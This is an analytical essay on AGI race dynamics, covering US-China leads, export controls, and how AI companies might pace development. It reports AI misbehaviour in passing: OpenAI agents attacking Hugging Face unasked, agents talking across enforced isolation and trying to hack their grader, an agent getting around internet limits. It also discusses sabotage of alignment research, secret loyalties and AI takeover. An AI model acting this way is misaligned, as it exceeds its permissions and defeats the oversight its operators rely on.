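An AI could design a drone swarm quickly, but people would still have to build the factories, train the operators and settle many disputes about how to use it. Fearon expects these tasks to slow the leader down. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. *Against racing to AGI* cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

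The history is a weaker guide if AI can also run robots and reorganise factories. Fearon himself thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whoever uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. But transforming an industry takes time, and a leader with only a few months at the peak of its advantage would probably have to rely on cyberattacks or persuasion, which don't need new factories.

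A rival might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three. If a rival could copy each new model one month after its completion, a six-month lead would shrink to one month. If capability doubled every month, the leader's model would then be twice as capable as the rival's instead of 64 times as capable.

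A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, so theft doesn't make the two sides equal. With a tenth as many chips as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the RAND collection, expects other states to stay close behind the United States and computing power to be their main limitation. The leader might also use its AI to improve its security, so it is uncertain how long theft would remain easy.

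### The premises of the race to AGI

*Against racing to AGI* attributes four premises to supporters of racing: AGI can be built soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four and argue that racing would still be a mistake.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AGI is feasible soon, hurrying leaves too little time to make it safe. When development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that a slowdown would also slow safety research, but they answer that many safety methods work only if developers can stop. A test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use to a company that has to release the model anyway.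 Better AI can also do only so much to speed up new laws and international agreements.

They give loss of control as another reason, besides factories and theft, to doubt that the first to superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. If people lose control of the leading AI during an intelligence explosion, no country has the advantage.

They grant that a hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, but argue that a country could win the race, align its AI, and still face catastrophe. Somebody could misuse the AI, a frightened rival could attack, or rapid change could cause one social system after another to break down. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems that follow instructions, until nobody could take it back. A supporter of racing could reply that a responsible winner would handle these dangers better than a hostile one. That may be true,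 but then the winner's character and institutions matter as much as its speed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the premise that others are racing, but they don't say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

They illustrate the argument with payoffs for each side, and warn that only the order of the numbers means much.

| View | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
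|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Racing is the better choice in the first two rows whatever the rival does. Doubt about a decisive advantage makes racing and restraint equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races, so a country with any suspicion that its rival will race would race too. Only the benefits of cooperation turn the game into a trust dilemma, where restraint is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one-third.

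The table probably understates how much it matters whether the winner can dominate the loser. Because the winner may be unable to, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. But then losing is also less terrible, so the payoff for holding back while the rival races should rise. If it rises from 0 to 0.5 in the last row, restraint is better when the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to hold back, rather than more than 33 per cent.

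### Why the belief is dangerous

A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack first. Suppose the state rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a war to prevent it at 20, and an attack would stop the rival's project half the time. Attacking is worthwhile if the state thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage. If the state rates the harm of war at 60, perhaps because the war could turn nuclear, attacking is never worthwhile.

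The calculation depends on the state's own estimate of the danger, which could be completely wrong. Mueller similarly argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents will survive, a government that disagreed with him might still go to war. People who promote racing by predicting world domination also give rivals a reason to fear being dominated.

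Brundage thinks AI could leave governments very little time to correct such mistakes. The Cold War rivals had years to develop theories of deterrence and ways to communicate, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons a preventive war might not happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it could see its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces many of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already go to war over it.

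Mueller adds that China might be content to follow the United States, copy its technology and put it to better use. In that case, it would rather spy on American laboratories than bomb them. But if the leader's improved security stops a rival from stealing the technology, the rival has more reason to consider an attack.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that a faster race could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she argues, it could help governments avoid misunderstandings by predicting how others would react to a blockade or sanctions.

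Her argument holds only if racing does not raise the yearly risk of war enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter period of uncertainty. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, to take an invented figure, a ten-year period would carry an 18 per cent risk of war and a three-year period 6 per cent. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 6.5 per cent, the three-year period would be as dangerous as the ten-year period at 2 per cent. Brundage expects fierce competition to raise the risk, because companies and governments under pressure take less care.

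Kreps makes her case only for a race in which governments can observe each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She admits that a state revealing its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Her argument is also stronger if AGI helps everyone than if it lets the winner dominate. If governments expect domination, a faster arrival gives them less time to find another way to avoid it, and clearer information may help the losing side judge exactly when to strike.

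### Who the winner would be

A country can't itself operate a superintelligence, though people often speak of America or China winning. A company will probably build the first superintelligence, and its executives and engineers will control it unless the government takes over. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might even doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI that an American company had built.

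For the American public to benefit from an American victory, the AI has to stay under human control, the people in charge of it have to answer to the government, and the government has to answer to voters. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is about half.

A small group could break the chain by using AI to stage a coup. Fearon cites a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how company leaders, heads of state or military officials could do this. Such leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them, or build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone.

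Such a coup could be easier than dominating another great power, because nuclear weapons protect a state from foreign invasion but don't protect its citizens from their own government. A president who seizes power also starts with an army and a police force, and may need AI mainly to replace the people who would refuse to take part. Fearon's reasons for doubting that a superintelligence could conquer the world therefore apply much less to a coup in the country that builds it.

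The winner might also be the AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence beyond human control could end up at the top of the international order, above the state that created it. Humans might help it get there. For instance, it could offer copies of itself to governments that have little to lose and hope to gain power over others.

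## How large a lead is, how long it lasts and what it buys

A leader that hopes to use its lead to work on safety needs to know how much time it has. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, so nobody can measure it exactly until the follower gets there. Analysts usually measure a slightly different gap, by testing the follower's best model and counting how many months earlier the leader first had one that good.

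*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the data analyst yaroslavvb (2026), defines a model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which a proprietary model scored at least as high on the same index. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and this lag doesn't measure how long Z.ai would need to gain the other nine points.

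A follower that has matched the leader's models from four months ago may need much longer than four months to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. It also reports that the top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. One explanation for the difference between four and seven months is that closed models had just improved unusually fast, so a follower improving at the normal rate would need the full seven months to catch up.

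The size of a lead also depends on when it is measured, because a follower's lag appears smallest on the day it releases a model. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth two months later. If a follower releases a model every three months and is four months behind at each release, its lag grows to seven months just before the next one.

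### Estimates from 2026

CAISI, the US government's testing body, borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − θ)].

CAISI reports models' ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by about ten. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

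CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models two months old. DeepSeek chose which results to report, whereas CAISI had committed to its tests in advance. Some of CAISI's tests also weren't public, so developers had less opportunity to prepare for them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the networks. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI warns against applying the result to other abilities.

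CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with an American model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest of these estimates, which is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five fields | About 8 months |
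| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open with closed models, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open with closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open with closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

The rows use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap grew or shrank during the year. The open models in these tests are Chinese, but Chinese companies keep some of their best models private, so the gap between open and closed models may make China look further behind the United States than it is. The seven-month average since 2023 compares the two countries directly, but it includes gaps from years ago. None of these estimates covers models that companies have built but not released.

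A model can also be ahead in one skill and far behind in another. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind them at hacking. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

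Differences in test scores can understate the gap between Chinese and American models, because scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 99 per cent on a school mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but when the task was to rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78. Some widely reported figures for the gap are differences in scores. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent and concluded that it had "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covered a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found a gap of 3 per cent on the LiveBench tests, down from 9 per cent in May. A gap of 3 per cent could mean a lead of a few weeks or many months, depending on the test.

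### Chips and export controls

Compute is an earlier indicator of where a lead is heading, because the chips developers install this year will train next year's models. Anthropic, an interested party, cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei's output of computing power is 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

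The first figure compares the output of two companies and leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers buy, smuggle or rent. The second assumes a change of policy, so neither figure measures how much compute China has now.

Assuming compute triples every year, a country with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would need 2.2 years to reach the leader's present level. Chinese models trail the leading models by much less than that, so Chinese developers either can use more chips than the ratio implies or make up for the shortage in other ways.

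In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic stresses evasion of the export controls on chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia. The controls didn't prevent this when the paper was published, because they covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

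Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg Intelligence figures, puts more weight on efficiency. He argues that Chinese researchers have learned to get more out of the hardware available in China, which could make the controls less effective. Prices are consistent with his view, since AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, DeepSeek's model did not get as far, and a company's prices may not reflect its costs.

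Better enforcement could widen the lead if evasion is what keeps China close, but it would achieve less if efficiency is. The evidence that chips still matter is fairly strong. Qian, who thinks Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat, still regards advanced chips and memory as China's main constraint, and argues that its plentiful electricity can't make up for the shortage. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". In November, Ahmed named export controls among the reasons why Chinese models might be falling further behind. This evidence suggests that controls slow China down, but it doesn't show how large a lead they could produce.

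Anthropic estimates that policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Suppose Chinese developers were seven months behind in May 2026. The lead would reach 12 months by January 2028 if they advanced at about 84 per cent of the American speed from then on, and 24 months if they advanced at about 61 per cent. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore requires only a modest slowdown in China, while the upper end requires a large one that starts at once and doesn't fade as Chinese companies adapt.

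### Distillation, theft and publication

In distillation, a developer sends a better model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the cost of working out how to produce them. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of deliberately and aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reports. Anthropic says the developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it wants Congress to make the practice clearly illegal.

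A developer can distil only what appears in the better model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of the best American models have safeguards against requests for attacks, so they provide few good examples to copy. Nobody has tested this explanation. If distillation is important, a leader could slow its rival by keeping its best model private, but the leader would lose the income from selling that model.

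Stealing a model's weights hurts the leader more than copying the model through its outputs, because the thief gets everything the model can do, including what its safeguards hide, and can get it before release. A leader that pauses to work on safety is particularly vulnerable. If a rival steals its best model in the second month of a six-month pause, the leader loses its lead with four months of safety work left. It therefore needs to improve its security before the pause begins.

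Leaders also give knowledge away. Rivals can adopt a new training method as soon as a company publishes it, and a company that releases a model's weights can never take them back. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, using fixes that programmers had published but users hadn't yet received.

One fairly certain use of a lead is to give defenders early access to the best closed models, so that they have some months to repair their systems before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and says that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. Such repairs reduce the risk of misuse, but reducing the risk of losing control requires the leader to delay its own next model.

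### How a company would spend its lead

Suppose a company is one month to a year ahead, and its managers will accept real losses to reduce the risk. It could use the lead in five steps.

1. It chooses in advance a level of capability at which it will stop.
2. On the way there, it improves its security and learns to monitor models that might work against it.
3. At the chosen level it stops training more capable models, and moves compute and staff to alignment and security.
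4. It tests whether the model it has is trustworthy enough to help build the next one.
5. It resumes while it still has some lead left, because the next model will need care too.

A company that stops at a low capability level runs little risk getting there, but it has to study weak models and gets little help from them. If it stops at a higher level, its models can do much of the safety research and more closely resemble the dangerous systems of the future, but people may already have lost control of them. A natural compromise is to stop when models could do most AI research, including safety research, if people could trust them. The company should stop sooner if its monitoring fails before then.

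Seven months is not much time for this. The next table shows what happens if a leader stops completely and its rival continues at its current speed.

| Lead at the start | After a one-year stop | After a two-year stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rival 8 months ahead | Rival 20 months ahead |
| 7 months | Rival 5 months ahead | Rival 17 months ahead |
| 12 months | Level | Rival 12 months ahead |
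| 24 months | Rival 12 months behind | Level |

If the safety work takes one to two years, a leader with today's lead can't finish it alone and stay ahead. Slowing down gains no more time for safety than stopping. A leader that is seven months ahead and drops to half speed stays in front for 14 months, but it makes seven months' worth of progress in that time, so it still gains only seven months.

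AI assistance could let the company do more safety research in the time it has. If it keeps two of its seven months in reserve, five are left for research. AI would have to make the work 2.4 times as fast to fit a year of research into those five months, and 4.8 times as fast to fit in two years. Writing code and running experiments may speed up that much. But checking the results may speed up much less, and people have to do it because a secretly misaligned model could sabotage research into its own alignment.

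The rival might also slow down. If Chinese developers progress half as fast without new American models to learn from, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. At the extreme, if nearly all their progress comes from copying or theft, American developers could slow to the speed Chinese developers would manage unaided and keep almost all of their lead.

A single American company's lead is much shorter than the country's, because its closest domestic competitors are often only weeks behind. American companies can therefore use the country's lead only if they all slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them.

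### Would a leader really spend it?

Even a country whose companies could act together might never find the right moment to use its lead for safety, because its leaders wouldn't know how large the lead was. Before Kimi K3 appeared, American officials and executives were reassured by estimates of six to 12 months, but Axios declared the lead erased the day after the release. A government that wants to be sure of staying ahead has to plan for the shortest plausible lead. If that lead is four months and the government keeps two in reserve, it has only two months left for safety.

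Better measurements of the lead might not help much. Qian writes that people in Washington answer evidence of an American lead in models by pointing to China's engineers, electricity or data. Qian thinks most of the alarm about these is misplaced. For example, of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But as long as officials keep moving from one worry to another, no test result will persuade them that the lead is large enough to give some of it up.

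The best argument for delaying a pause is that leads grow, as Anthropic expects. If Anthropic is right, a company that pauses for a month today loses more than a month of progress, so it always seems wiser to extend the lead first and pause later. The same reasoning will apply next year, and it will apply most strongly during an intelligence explosion, when stopping matters most. Companies that stop also lose customers and investors, which gives them another reason to delay.

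One remedy for endless postponement is to set in advance the capability level that triggers a stop and the length of the stop, and to let outsiders check both. Amodei's rule that a slowdown should be no longer than the lead sets only a maximum. A promise to use at least a certain share of the lead for the slowdown would do more to prevent postponement.

A company convinced of the danger could take the more drastic step of stopping for as long as the safety work takes, letting others overtake it, and sharing its methods with them. Sacrificing its lead would be believable evidence that it meant its warnings. But the new leader might ignore the methods, and few chief executives would agree to come second.

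### Whether a larger lead helps negotiations

If no leader can gain enough time alone, a lead might still help to reach an agreement. Anthropic claims that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

A large lead could make a freeze easier to agree on. A rival that expects to fall from seven months behind to 24 months behind has an incentive to accept a freeze now, while a rival that expects to catch up would rather wait. A large lead also makes cheating less dangerous for the leader. If a secret Chinese project needs two years to reach the American level, inspectors have two years to find it, so Washington could accept less intrusive inspection.

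But each reason has a counterargument. The prospect of a 24-month lead makes China keener to sign but the United States less keen, because Washington could get better terms by waiting. A lead that large would protect the United States if China cheated, but China could do nothing if the United States broke the agreement. In the earlier models, too, followers distrust the promises of a leader that is too strong to punish, and a follower that is far behind may gamble.

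Events give each side some support. In September 2026, after four years of chip controls and a week after the accusations about distillation, Chinese officials were warning about the risks of AI and Xi Jinping was preparing to visit Washington. American pressure clearly hasn't ended contact. But it may have made a serious agreement harder to reach, because Beijing can easily see a proposal to slow down as another way to keep China behind.

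Whether a lead helps secure an agreement depends largely on whether the leader is willing to trade it away. If the United States offered to relax its chip controls in return for limits on AI development that both sides could verify, China would have a reason to negotiate. If the United States instead tries to keep its lead as large as possible, as Amodei recommends, it can't make that offer, and China gains nothing by agreeing to slow down.

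## Careful companies and pacing within the industry

An AI company that slows down alone gains little time for safety, because its American competitors are often only weeks behind. It might still lower the risk by changing how the rest of the industry behaves. Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees, explains the theory behind the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and calls this theory the "race to the top".

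A careful company builds models as good as anyone's, so its researchers can study the systems most likely to be dangerous. It publishes its safety methods for competitors to adopt. Its reputation attracts staff and customers, and competitors copy its practices to win them back. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. None of this requires the company to reach superintelligence first, although Amodei thinks a leader has more influence.

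Amodei gives recruitment as an example. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. Practices that do little harm to a company's business should also spread more easily. A competitor loses almost nothing by publishing a safety report to please recruits, but if it copies a long delay, it loses customers to companies that don't.

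### Each careful company is also another competitor

Amodei admits that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field, and the industry's history supports this. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they feared AGI and trusted a nonprofit more than Google's commercial laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI later decided that it was safest to release AI to many people quickly, so that they would expose its flaws. Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By then Anthropic was competing with both OpenAI and Google.

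Whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk on balance depends on how much it shortens the time everyone has to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that each extra year of preparation cuts the risk by a tenth. If the newcomer brings dangerous AI forward by two years, the risk rises to about 25 per cent. Its research and the example it sets would then have to cut that risk by 19 per cent to bring it back to 20 per cent.

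Nobody has measured either effect. The loss of time was probably greatest when there were few strong laboratories. Closing Anthropic today would save little time, so the theory is easier to defend as a reason to keep Anthropic open than as a reason to have founded it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a possible trigger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader gives up safety because a rival is close behind, so a rival that promised to help instead would let the leader be more careful. The promise also fitted OpenAI's stated purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the goal was for AGI to go well, not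 for OpenAI to build it.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and the charter left the details to later agreements. In 2026 OpenAI was still competing. Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now say they want an industry in which many companies succeed, as People Matters reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That goal is hard to reconcile with a promise to join the leader. The change of emphasis is defensible, because a merger of the strongest laboratories would concentrate power. Altman warned against control by a handful of companies in an August interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026).

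### A norm that spread and a promise that didn't last

The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It committed the company to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called the policy the first of its kind and noted that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety plans. Governments deserve part of the credit, because they asked companies for such commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

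The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy was its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a similar exception. Companies would set themselves speed limits but could exceed them to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company has the exception and considers itself the careful one, nobody slows down. The leading companies are also so close together that none of them keeps a significant lead for long.

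### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

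In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that every AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

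Amodei saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models at the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Employees of AI companies had made a related demand in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. This was a more modest demand than an immediate slowdown.

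OpenAI stopped some of its work before Anthropic did. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and used this to argue for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

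### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan has three steps, beginning with embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models.

Evaluators can reassure a company that its rivals aren't secretly racing, which can make pacing stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This works only if every leading company has evaluators, and it doesn't reduce what a company loses by slowing down.

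In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six METR employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Other evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

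Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that if AI companies paid the evaluators, they would depend on the people they judge, and if somebody else paid them much less than the $400,000 that Anthropic offers junior staff, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement could come to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts Andersen approved.

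In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. This addresses one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. The small number of evaluators is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

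METR has nevertheless published at least one finding that matters for pacing. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Rivals could use such a finding to hold Anthropic to its promises or take it as a reason to hurry.

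### Common limits and competition law

The next step in Amodei's plan is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Such an agreement would change their incentives more than evaluators can, because a company that slows down loses less if its competitors slow down too.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products. An agreement to delay better models could look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or a regulator could impose the same limit on every company so that they wouldn't need an agreement.

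On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to set common limits. He wants companies to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A better model has a lower perplexity. Companies would commit not to go below a certain value until people were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on its own internal code. On the usual definition, they convert into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text:

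probability = exp(−log-perplexity).

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences accompany large changes in what models can do, and nobody can predict those changes from the numbers. The measure also covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that companies then use to teach it to solve problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress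 between 2023 and late 2025. Pachocki himself lists further problems, including that companies use different training data and tests.

Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), praises Pachocki's contribution but says that a complete system of limits would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. The exchange is a small example of a race to the top, in which Anthropic followed OpenAI's lead. It also fits the pattern that information spreads more easily than restraint, since publishing a graph did not slow either company down.

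Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raising the limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. They argue that even a well-aligned system could escape control if people could no longer understand it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders also can't reproduce perplexity figures that come from OpenAI's private code.

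Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as commitments that each company could adopt on its own. Separate commitments may carry less legal risk than a formal agreement, but they are easier to abandon, as Anthropic's change to its scaling policy shows.

### The law Amodei wants

Amodei published the second part of his essay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he sets out five principles for legislation. The principles partly answer Karpf's earlier accusation that he wanted the industry to regulate itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes each principle.

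| Principle | What the law would require | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | Companies write the reports about themselves |
| Testing and audits | The government or licensed testers examine models, and authorities can block training, internal use or release | Testers may not recognise a dangerous model |
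| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get employee-like access | Companies withhold trade secrets |
| Waiting period | A much more capable model can't help improve its successor for 60 to 90 days, or longer if the regulator decides | Each new model can still be a large step up |
| Safety thresholds | Authorities can block models that reach a set capability level without matching safeguards | Regulators need a reliable measure of capability |

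Under voluntary pacing, companies can lose customers to domestic rivals that refuse to slow down, and an agreement to slow down together might break competition law. A law requiring all domestic companies to slow down would solve both problems, and the government would check compliance instead of the companies.

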